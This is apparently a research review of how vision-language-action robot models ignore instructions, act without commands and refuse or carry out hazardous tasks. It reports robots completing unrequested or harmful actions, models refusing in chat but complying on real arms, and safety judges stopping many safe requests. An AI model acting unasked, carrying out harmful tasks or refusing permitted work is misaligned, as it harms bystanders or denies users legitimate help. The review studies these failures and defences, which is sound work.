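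Both a scene shortcut and an instruction shortcut can lead a robot to the usual object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by recording where the gripper first closed. It used five LIBERO-Object scenes and requests for which the usual object and the requested object's training place were in different spots. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the usual object in all 100 of their episodes, and the small model SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200.

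The π models, by contrast, usually went to the place where the requested object had stood in training, although a different object stood there now. π0 did so in 197 of 200 episodes, a variant called π0-FAST in 191, and π0.5 in 157. The object's name in the instruction therefore did affect where these arms went. But π0.5 closed its gripper on the requested object in only 2 of the 200 episodes.

Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 went for the usual object in 86.5% of trials, but in Zhang and colleagues' test it did so in only 36 of 200 (18%). The choice of requests may explain part of the difference. LIBERO-Object places its targets in only two positions, so for some requests the usual object is in the remembered place, and both shortcuts lead the robot there.

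The version of the model seems to matter too. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, also asked for each of the five other objects, but used a different public version of π0.5. That version completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Some of the 28% may be instruction shortcuts that happened to succeed because the requested object was in its training place. The figures vary across the three studies, but in each one π0.5 handled the requested object in only a minority of episodes.

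### Nonsense instructions

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models respond to language at all. In one condition, they replaced the object words in the instruction with random nouns such as "volcano" or "trophy". In another, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about an object falling off another. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot still completed the original task. With the correct instruction, every model scored at least 97% on both suites.

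| Model | LIBERO-Object, random nouns | LIBERO-Object, random sentence | LIBERO-Goal, random nouns | LIBERO-Goal, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.4 | 52.8 | 75.2 | 4.0 |
| FastWAM | 92.6 | 87.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 83.4 | 49.2 | 61.4 | 12.0 |

The high scores with random nouns are weaker evidence than they look. The software's list of replaceable object words includes "butter", "cheese" and "basket" but not "milk", "ketchup", "soup", "dressing" or "juice". Going by that list, half of the LIBERO-Object instructions still named the right item. "Stove" isn't on the list either, so the LIBERO-Goal instruction "turn on the stove" did not change.

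The random sentences give no such clues, and they lowered success even on LIBERO-Object, where the scene is enough to identify the task. The models therefore do respond to language. But in all four models, a random sentence disrupted the usual task more than a valid request for another object did. GR00T N1.7 completed the usual task in 52.8% of episodes after a random sentence and in 90.9% after a request for another object. In these scenes, the instruction's similarity to the training instructions seems to matter most, and much more than the object it names.

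Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the models. For one successful episode per model, they converted activations at intermediate layers into movements and compared these movements across instructions. Random sentences generally changed the predicted movements most, naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an absent object changed them least.

### Recovering the requested object with a linear probe

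When the arm goes to the wrong object, the name of the right one may have been lost somewhere in the network. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on all 60 combinations of scene and requested object in LIBERO-Object, and on 36 combinations from the real robot. At each layer they studied, they averaged the activations across the instruction's tokens into a single list of numbers.

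The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, which gives every possible object a score, and picks the object with the highest score. The researchers chose the weights by ridge regression:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \lVert XW + \mathbf{1}b^{\top} - Y \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X$ holds the averaged activations for one combination. The matching row of $Y$ has a 1 for the requested object and 0 for the others. $W$ contains the weights, $b$ contains a constant for each object, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds the constants to every row. The first term measures the probe's error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise a small set of examples.

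The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly on combinations that had not been used to fit them, before and after the models were fine-tuned. Separate probes identified the scene almost as well. The network therefore still encoded the object's name while the arm was reaching for something else.

A probe can detect information about the instruction in the network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. For example, if one activation is high whenever the instruction contains "milk", a probe can use it to recognise every request for milk, even if no later part of the network does. Jiang and colleagues make the same point, and add that a successful probe doesn't show that the network connected the word to the right object in the image. Their probes also read activations at the instruction's own tokens, where the word entered the network, so finding it there is unsurprising.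 To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the computation, for instance by blocking a pathway or inserting activations from another run, and observe what the arm does.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the words contribute to the movement. For each input token, they combined the attention it receives from the action tokens with the information it passes on, summed the result over all layers, and calculated each token's share of the total. In π0.5, instruction tokens accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% in LIBERO, 9.7% on the real arm and about 1.7% in a two-armed simulation called RoboTwin 2.0. This share is a poor guide to how much the behaviour depends on the instruction, because it hardly varied within LIBERO, although a random sentence does far more harm on LIBERO-Goal than on LIBERO-Object.

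Attention can also show whether a word is linked to the right part of the image. Jiang and colleagues present an example in which they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the item's name stayed on the tomato sauce. BBQ sauce may be unrepresentative, because Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's attention hardly distinguishes it from other objects. Across their five scenes, however, the requested object received 4.5 times as much attention from its own name as an average part of the image did. So π0.5 often locates the right object, but the arm still goes elsewhere.

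Fine-tuning seems to contribute to this. Jiang and colleagues split the variation in the instruction activations into 12 components and measured how much of each depended on the scene and how much on the requested object. After fine-tuning, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the object at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. They don't claim that this shift causes the failures.

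### Why the same models obey on LIBERO-Goal

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Xie and Alanwar replaced OpenVLA-OFT's usual instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene, and recorded which task it completed first. On LIBERO-Goal, it completed the requested task in 97% of episodes. On LIBERO-Object, it did so in 0% to 1% and completed the usual task in nearly all the rest. These results came from versions of the model fine-tuned separately for each suite, but a single version trained on all the suites gave almost the same results, 98% and 0%. Jang and colleagues also found that the instruction determined which LIBERO-Goal task two GR00T checkpoints carried out.

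This is probably because LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks share one layout, so a model can't learn them without the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) tested this by training a VLA model on all four suites without ever giving it an instruction. The model succeeded in 99.6% of episodes on LIBERO-Object, 90.2% on LIBERO-Spatial and 86.0% on LIBERO-Long, but only 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal. The same kind of model trained with instructions succeeded in 97.4% of LIBERO-Goal episodes.

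In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all the suites succeeded in only 10% of LIBERO-Goal episodes when the instruction was unreadable. This also casts doubt on a finding in LIBERO-Plus, where Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions significantly hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on the long suite, and suggest that longer tasks need more guidance.

Lian and colleagues describe the difference between the suites in terms of information. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, beyond what the scene already reveals, has an upper limit:

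$$I(a; \ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

$H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known, and it is the most uncertainty that observing the action can remove. In LIBERO-Goal, ten equally likely tasks share a scene, so the limit is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. In LIBERO-Object, the scene determines the instruction, so the limit is zero, and the instruction can't add any information about the action beyond what the scene provides. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) also attributes poor instruction following on LIBERO to low $H(\ell \mid v)$.

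Lian and colleagues go further and say that the limit prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. But the limit only describes the demonstrations, and a policy that always found the named object would fit them just as well. The demonstrations don't determine what a policy will do when the scene and the instruction conflict, so OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 can behave as differently as they do on the same suite.

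### How well the explanation has held up

The explanation rests mostly on a comparison of a few suites, and LIBERO-Spatial fits it only partly. The layout identifies the task there too, but when the instructions were unreadable, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to between 61% and 64%, while it stayed at 97% or above on LIBERO-Object.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to create a scene shortcut. They trained the original OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every main-camera image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The image therefore identified the task, as it does in LIBERO-Object, and the model could have learned to ignore the instruction. But when the square's colour matched a different task from the one in the instruction, the model still followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares.

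They suggest that OpenVLA could already process instructions when this training began, so using the words reduced its error before it had learned what the colours meant. On this view, the demonstrations determine whether a model needs the instruction, but when either of two cues would be enough, the model tends to rely on the one it can already use. A small square is also a much fainter cue than an arrangement of groceries. In Xing and colleagues' two-camera experiment, by contrast, π0 did learn to rely on the camera view, until they added a third object. Training data can therefore create and remove these shortcuts, but nobody can yet predict reliably from a dataset which cue a model will use.

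### Homes with many possible tasks

At a kitchen counter, as in LIBERO-Goal, someone might ask for any of several tasks in the same scene, so a robot that infers the task from the scene will often be wrong. Whether a robot learns to do this depends on how people recorded the demonstrations. If they recorded only one task in each kitchen, the scene predicts the task, as in LIBERO-Object, no matter how many kitchens they visited.

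Training in varied kitchens doesn't necessarily make a model follow instructions. Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions for 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. It succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. In two large collections of real robot recordings, leaving out the instructions raised the training error from 0.08 to 0.13. This increase suggests that the instructions in those recordings carried some information, although Lian and colleagues call the two values comparable.

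One remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, and another is to change the training objective. LangForce adds a term that rewards the model when its planned action reveals more about the instruction than the scene alone does. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, although none of the instructions in those tests conflicted with the scene.

Even a model that followed every instruction in LIBERO-Goal would not be reliable enough for a home. It only has to distinguish ten instructions, all seen in training, in a layout that hardly changes. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could put the bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. When they moved the objects in LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. A household robot with the same weakness could carry out every request it was trained on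 and still reach for the wrong object after someone has tidied the kitchen.

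## Why does the robot act when it should hold still or refuse?

Even a robot that matches every instruction to the right task needs a sensible response when no instruction arrives or when it shouldn't carry out the one it receives. Often the right response is to hold still, but VLA training data contains almost no examples of this. A demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and Jang and colleagues point out that some developers also delete the steps in which the arm doesn't move. The trained model therefore produces an action chunk for any input, including a blank instruction left by failed speech recognition or a sentence picked up from somebody else's conversation.

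The usual scoring hides these unwanted actions. An episode succeeds only if the robot completes the requested task, so a robot that waits and a robot that does some other task both count as failures. With an empty instruction, one model in Jang and colleagues' tests completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 63% of episodes, but it completed the task assigned to the episode in only 6.5%, so its score makes it look almost inactive. The score also doesn't count anything the robot damages on the way.

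### Starting without an instruction

Jang and colleagues measured whether a robot starts at all. They took 200 starting states from LIBERO-Goal, 20 for each of its ten tasks. Each condition used the same states and random seeds, so only the instruction differed. After every step, software checked whether any of the ten tasks was complete. They counted the robot as not having started only if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting point, touched nothing and completed none of the tasks.

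The researchers tested five public checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) and a sixth that they fine-tuned themselves from a GR00T N1.7 checkpoint. With an empty instruction, all six started moving the robot in all 200 episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each checkpoint completed a task that nobody had requested.

| Checkpoint | Empty instruction | "do something" | "xxx" |
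|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 (researchers' version) | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 |
| Evo-1 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA's version) | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| FastWAM | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The results are much the same for "xxx", which isn't a request, as for "do something", which arguably is. SmolVLA still moved, despite its low figures. With an empty instruction, its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. After "do something", it usually touched nothing, but its arm still travelled a median of 42 cm in the episodes where it touched nothing.

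The scenes were identical, so each checkpoint's tendency to perform one task more than others must come from its training. This tendency does not determine every outcome. When the researchers changed only the random noise from which the GR00T checkpoints generate their movements, the same starting state led to the same outcome in just 47% to 65% of cases.

When the two GR00T checkpoints were also told to do a different task in the same scene, they completed it in 92% and 96% of episodes, so they were clearly using the words. But when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", neither held still in any of its 200 episodes, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73%. The researchers' own checkpoint was the only one of the two given requests involving absent objects, such as "open the refrigerator door", and it responded in the same way.

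In these models, then, the instruction determines which task the robot does but not whether it does one. The training data would lead us to expect this, since every demonstration required the model to choose a task but never to decide whether to begin. The evidence on impossible requests is narrow, though, because it comes from two checkpoints with the same architecture in one simulated kitchen.

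### Three ways to keep the arm still

The simplest remedy that Jang and colleagues tried was to add the opening sentence "if no task is given do not move". It never stopped any of the six checkpoints from moving. In three of them it increased the number of unrequested tasks, and SmolVLA's success rate on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The models apparently treated the sentence as part of a task description rather than as a condition on moving. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but nothing in the training data would have taught the models what "do not move" means.

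Their second remedy was a gate outside the model. At the start of an episode, it requests two action chunks for the same images and the same random noise, one with the given instruction and one with an empty instruction. If the chunks are nearly the same, the words have made no difference, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. Let $a_k(\ell)$ be step $k$ of the chunk for instruction $\ell$, $a_k(\varnothing)$ the same step for the empty instruction, $K$ the number of steps, and $\sigma$ the typical spread of each dimension of movement. The distance between the chunks is

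$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \frac{a_k(\ell)-a_k(\varnothing)}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2$$

The robot is allowed to start only if $d$ exceeds a threshold. To set it, the researchers gave each model the same instruction several times with different random noise, measured the distances between the resulting chunks, and took the 95th percentile. For their own GR00T version, the threshold was 1.18. The median distance was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for real instructions, so the two were easy to separate.

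For the third remedy, the researchers fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 again, but replaced 15% of the instructions with blanks, neutral sentences or random letters, and made holding still the correct action for those samples. Across three random seeds, success on real instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%, compared with 92.5% without the replacements.

The next table gives the results of the first two remedies as percentages. "Held still" covers the empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx", and the last three columns show success on real instructions.

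| Checkpoint | Held still with the gate | Success, no remedy | Success, added sentence | Success, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66–100 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 (researchers' version) | 98.5–100 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Evo-1 | 100 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA's version) | 99–100 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| FastWAM | 96–100 | 95.5 | 82.0 | 95.5 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 75.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 |

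The gate worked well for five checkpoints and badly for π0.5, where it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of the real instructions. The blocked instructions were concentrated in three tasks, one of which was the task π0.5 does most often without an instruction. This is expected, because the chunks produced with and without an instruction look alike when the instruction asks for what the robot would have done anyway. The gate also works only at the start. By step 75, the GR00T version's chunks for different real instructions were usually closer together than the threshold, so a later check would have stopped the robot while it was following a real instruction.

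After the fine-tuning, the robot completed no task in 1,800 episodes with blank, neutral or nonsense instructions, and it almost never touched anything. But its arm tended to drift as tiny movements added up. With one seed, the arm stayed within the 5 cm limit for holding still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, depending on the input. With another, it did so in only 1% to 57%. These rates exaggerate the difference, because the median drifts, about 3 cm and 5 to 8 cm respectively, were on either side of the limit.

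The fine-tuned versions had a more serious weakness when the instruction named an object missing from the scene. All three began acting every time and completed an unrequested task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as the version without this training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but recognising an impossible task requires comparing the text with the scene. The gate's tests didn't include impossible requests, but the gate would probably let many through because it checks only whether the words change the first movement.

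### Blocking movement when there is no command

An even simpler safeguard is to block all movement until a command arrives. This solves the problem of the empty instruction where an operator types or confirms every command. Jang and colleagues calculated from episodes they had already recorded that such a block would have prevented the 188 tasks π0.5 completed with an empty instruction, but not the 180 it completed after "do something" or the 173 after "xxx". The block would also have let impossible requests through, because it checks only whether there is a command, not whether the command asks for something specific and feasible.

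A person or another system then has to check the commands. Many robots get their instructions from a vision-language model that acts as a planner, but planners often accept instructions they shouldn't, too. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested several planners on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some named a missing object ("give me the rubber duck"), some were ambiguous or impossible, and some needed a sense the robot lacks ("does the orange smell bad?"). The best planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, did so in 16.5%.

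Prompting does help planners, however, and the best prompts raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score to 93.6%. A planner answers in text, so it can write that a requested rubber duck isn't there, whereas the VLA models in these tests can only output movements. This may be why adding a warning sentence to the prompt helps planners but not these VLA models. Every instruction in this benchmark called for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. Interpreting the 93.6% therefore also requires knowing how often the same prompt makes the planner refuse reasonable requests.

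### False premises

A request can look normal and still rest on a mistake, such as that the bowl is next to the stove when it isn't. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, rewrote the instructions of 40 LIBERO tasks to create 1,413 such conflicts. Some instructions contradict themselves, some refer to an object that isn't there, some describe a spatial relation that doesn't hold, and some require something physically impossible. They left the scenes unchanged and paired each episode with one that has the same starting state but a valid instruction.

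All eight models completed the original task less often when the premise was false, but most still did so more than half the time. π0.5 fell from 94.5% to 77.2%, and OpenVLA-OFT from 98.3% to 71.1%. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5's rate hardly changed (95.0% and 93.8%).

The scene shortcut probably explains part of this, since a policy can complete much of LIBERO without using the instruction. The benchmark can't distinguish a robot that fails to detect the false premise from one that detects it but has no way to stop. Jang and colleagues' results are more informative here because their GR00T checkpoints did use the instruction and still moved.

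A robot that fails to complete a task after a false instruction may have attempted it rather than refused. Hou and colleagues examined failed episodes where the same model had succeeded with the valid instruction, and compared how far the gripper moved towards the original object in each case. If it got 30 cm closer with the valid instruction and 21 cm closer with the false one, the ratio is 0.7. Across the eight models, the average ratio ranged from 0.59 to 0.74. The movements were only 13% to 37% smaller than normal. Many of the robots were evidently still attempting the task and failed later for some other reason, a pattern the researchers call *failed persistence*.

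Hou and colleagues also report that the first 20 actions closely resembled those in the valid episodes. This is weaker evidence, because both arms start from the same place and have had little time to move apart. Results also vary widely around the averages, and they don't claim that every failure was persistence.

Asking the models to check the premises first gave mixed results. For π0-FAST, the extra prompt reduced completion by 20.8 percentage points when the premise was false, but by 38.8 points when it was true. A test with only false premises would have made the prompt look like an improvement.

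### Harmful tasks the robot can do

Robots should refuse some requests even when they are clear and feasible. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that need almost the same movements but differ in whether the result is harmful. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. Other pairs have it put something in a harmless slot or a power socket, and hand a baby a safe or a dangerous object. If a robot can do the safe version, lack of skill alone can't explain why it fails to do the harmful one.

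In one experiment, four VLA models were fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only, then tested on ten pairs of safe and harmful tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the harmful ones, because the skills carried over. By the end of training, π0 succeeded at 36% of safe attempts and 33% of harmful ones.

The researchers also recorded when a robot reached the point just before the harm, such as holding a fork at the socket. π0 reached that point in 61% of harmful episodes, almost twice as often as it completed the harm. Counting only completed harm would therefore make a clumsy robot look cautious. On the socket task, the model NORA completed the harmful action slightly less often than another model, VLA-Adapter (34% versus 36%), but reached the point just before it more often (62% versus 46%).

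To teach refusal, Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the robot receives a harmful instruction, moves towards the work area, then turns back to its resting position. They mixed these in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations. π0's success rate on harmful tasks fell from 0.33 to 0.04, and the rate at which it reached the critical point fell from 0.61 to 0.06. Its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 0.36. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby and a disconnected power strip, success on harmful tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks was 46.0% before and 47.4% after.

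This is far better than any result from the added sentences, and it shows that a VLA model can learn to turn back. But the refusal demonstrations came from the same set of scenarios as the tests, so the result doesn't show how the robot would respond to a new kind of hazard. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs whose safe and harmful versions looked or sounded alike, including the baby task. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned surface patterns, much as Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned models had learned what a non-task looks like.

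Chen and colleagues also left the robot's model unchanged and had a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judge each request from the instruction and a camera image. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test, but none of the hazards to property. When the robot was about to throw away valuables, it rated the risk at 0.10 and allowed the action. Putting a ring in the bin doesn't burn or break anything, so recognising the harm requires knowing that somebody would want to keep the ring.

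The judge relied heavily on the text. With the image alone, it caught 24% of hazards. With the text alone, it caught 92%, but it also stopped 25% of safe tasks. With both, it caught 83% of hazards and stopped 14% of safe tasks.

General-purpose models that refuse harmful requests in text may not refuse them when controlling a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), two models refused 76% and 100% of harmful requests in text, but none of them in 201 trials on a real robot.

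### Damage on the way to success

A robot can also do exactly what someone asked and knock over the salt on the way. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how often this happens by adding safety checks to existing benchmarks without changing the tasks. The checks cover eight things:

- the force with which the arm hits furniture
- the force with which a held object hits furniture
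- the highest contact force overall
- movement of objects that aren't part of the task
- tilting of a carried object
- slipping of a held object
- strain on the joints
- the arm hitting itself

A check applies only where it makes sense. For example, the 15° tilt limit doesn't apply when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

Fifteen of the policies tested on LIBERO succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but each broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful episodes included a violation, depending on the policy. Success rates ranged from 32% to 82%, but policies with higher rates weren't much safer. The most successful policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, stayed within the limits in only half of its episodes.

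Some of these violations are minor. The limit for moving a bystander object is 5 mm, and a contact force of 201 newtons counts as a violation when the limit is 200. Fan and colleagues therefore also score severity. If $x$ is the worst value reached, $\tau$ the limit and $s$ a value they consider severe, then for a quantity that should stay low the score is

$$v = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ x-\tau)}{s-\tau}\right)$$

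With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe value of 400, a force of 201 scores 0.005 and a force of 300 scores 0.5. On this measure, π0 had the most severe violations in RoboCasa-365. It still had the fewest unsafe successes, partly because it rarely succeeded.

The benchmark's absolute rates are uncertain because its simulator doesn't model brief impacts accurately and some tasks may be almost impossible to do within the limits. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a limit. The problem also appeared on a small real arm, where 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe.

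Robots tend to be less safe when they fail at a task. In Fan and colleagues' data, 58% of failed episodes included a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another safety benchmark, also found that weaker models fail more dangerously than stronger ones.

Neither imitation nor the success score penalises a rough path to the goal, so an obvious step is to train the model to avoid one. Fan and colleagues paired successful π0.5 episodes that started from the same state, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. The share of safe episodes on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

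### Training with a limit on harm

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, build harm into the training objective of reinforcement learning. The robot earns reward for completing tasks and incurs a cost of 1 for each recorded violation, such as colliding with something it saw earlier, damaging fragile objects nearby or touching a hot stove. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\ J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\theta) \le b_i \ \text{ for each } i$$

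$J_r$ is the expected total reward for the policy with parameters $\theta$, $J_{c_i}$ is its expected total cost from violations of type $i$, and $b_i$ is the limit on that cost. Both totals weight later steps slightly less.

To train a network on this, one turns the limits into adjustable penalties:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[-J_r(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\theta) - b_i\big)\Big]$$

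The paper prints this formula without $b_i$, but it needs these limits for the method to work as described. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weights $\lambda_i$. Suppose the limit is 2 and the policy's expected cost is 5. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.5. Because the policy is over the limit, the weight increases, perhaps to 1, and the penalty for the same behaviour rises to 3. Once the expected cost falls below 2, the weight shrinks, and completing tasks matters more again.

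The researchers compared the result with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success alone. The tests took place in simulated homes. Cost is the average number of violations per episode.

| Task | Success, FLaRe (%) | Success, SafeVLA (%) | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2 | 86.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2 | 92.8 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
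| Find and pick up | 60.5 | 63.7 | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%. The paper's 3.85% gain in success rate is relative, and amounts to about 3 percentage points. On the object-finding task, none of the fixed penalties tested matched the method's success rate while keeping cost within the limit. Training without homes designed to provoke accidents raised the cost on that task from 1.9 to 5.0.

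The most relevant test of refusal used tasks deliberately made practically impossible. FLaRe's robot kept bumping into things and reached an average safety cost of 71.7. SafeVLA's robot also failed, but its cost was 2.2. It had learned to do much less damage while attempting the task, but not to decline it.

The limits apply to averages, so a single episode can still go badly wrong. Eight violations per fetching task is also a lot for a home, and the method covers only the harms that someone has listed. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this kind of training for leaving some violations in place or making robots too cautious. ShieldVLA's method estimates which situations are still safe, pursues the task in those, and concentrates on recovery when the situation is close to becoming unsafe. It reports an average safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's and a success rate 0.13 higher.

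### The cost of refusing too often

A robot that never moved would pass nearly every test of restraint described here. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that blind obedience is unsafe for robots among people, but outright refusal can undermine trust and cooperation. Stricter limits can also make a robot less useful. When Zhang and colleagues halved SafeVLA's cost limit, violations in an object-finding task fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per episode, but the success rate also fell, from 86% to 82%.

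Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most requests in a home are harmless. Averaged over the seven types of hazard, Chen and colleagues' judge caught 77% of harmful tasks and stopped 10% of safe ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a judge with those rates would stop about 130 safe requests for each harmful one it caught. The real ratio would probably be lower, since the safe tasks in that test were designed to resemble harmful ones. But for tasks related to fire, the judge stopped a third of the safe ones, which would make a cooking robot frustrating to use.

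A robot can often ask instead of obeying or refusing. *CATWAY* (2026) treats acting, asking and refusing as three separate decisions, with thresholds that depend on how bad each mistake would be, and notes that a recent benchmark scores asking and refusing as the same outcome. A simple version of such a rule shows why the difference matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is acceptable. Suppose the loss is 100 for carrying out a bad request, 5 for refusing a good one, and 1 for asking. The expected loss is $100(1-p)$ for acting and $5p$ for refusing. The robot should act if $p$ is above 0.99, refuse if it is below 0.2, and ask in between. If it couldn't ask, it would have to refuse whenever $p$ was below about 0.95, including many requests that were probably fine.

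## What happens inside the model when the robot does the wrong thing?

A robot asked for the milk may pick up the ketchup even when the model has processed the word "milk". Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to identify the requested object from the network's activations while the arm was reaching for a different one. The model may have lost the ability to find the named object in the image, it may find the object but not use that information, or it may use the information while something else has a stronger effect on the arm. Probes can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers alter parts of the computation and observe how the movement changes.

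### Copying activations between runs

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model twice with the same images but different instructions, such as "put the mug on the left plate" and "put the mug on the right plate". Researchers call the run with the original instruction clean and the other one corrupted. They then repeat the corrupted run, but at one layer they replace its activations with those saved from the clean run. Wulff and Cangelosi define the effect of layer $\ell$ as

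$$\mathrm{AcP}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})$$

where $a_\ell$ stands for the layer's activations and $M$ is a measure of the output. They use the flow-matching loss, the squared distance between the model's estimated path and the demonstrated one. Suppose the loss is 0.10 in the clean run and 0.30 in the corrupted run, and restoring layer 3 lowers it to 0.15. The effect is then −0.15, so layer 3 carries most of the difference that the word "left" makes.

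Patching takes a separate run for every layer and position, which is slow in a large model. A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the difference between the two sets of activations by the slope of $M$:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) = (a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})^{\top}\, \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} M$$

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the step that training uses to calculate slopes) are enough to estimate the effect of patching each layer. The estimate assumes that $M$ changes in a straight line between the two sets of activations, so it can be badly wrong where $M$ curves. For example, if $M = a^2$ and patching changes $a$ from 0 to 2, $M$ rises by 4, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at $a = 0$ is zero.

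Wulff and Cangelosi compared actual patching with estimates that take less compute, using the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations. They changed the instructions by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, reversing directions, naming objects that weren't in the scene, or leaving the instruction blank. The correlation between the estimates and the patching results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for several of π0.5's layers were close to zero although actual patching had a large effect. A researcher who used only the estimates could therefore overlook layers that matter.

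In both models, the instruction had its strongest effects in the early layers. In GR00T N1.7, the size of the effects followed the pattern of layers that read the vision-language model's output, though Wulff and Cangelosi treat this link to the architecture as a hypothesis. π0.5 also showed effects in some later layers. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost no more effect than using a synonym, which is consistent with the model's tendency to start acting on impossible requests.

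These tests show where words influence the predicted movement, but not whether the model understands them, because the loss always compares the prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction is changed to "right" and the model correctly aims for the right plate, that still counts as an error.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, extended patching from single predictions to whole episodes. They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully did task A. Then they gave it the scene and instruction of task B and, at every step $t$, overwrote its activations with the recorded ones:

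$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

In π0.5, they did this in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, for all 50 actions in the chunk. The policy might still adapt the task to the new scene if those activations encoded it in general terms, but the arm should retrace its path from task A if they encoded a movement to particular coordinates.

π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%. To decide which task an arm was following, Grant and colleagues compared its actions with those from ordinary runs of both tasks:

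$$\Delta_t = \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}\big) - \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}\big)$$

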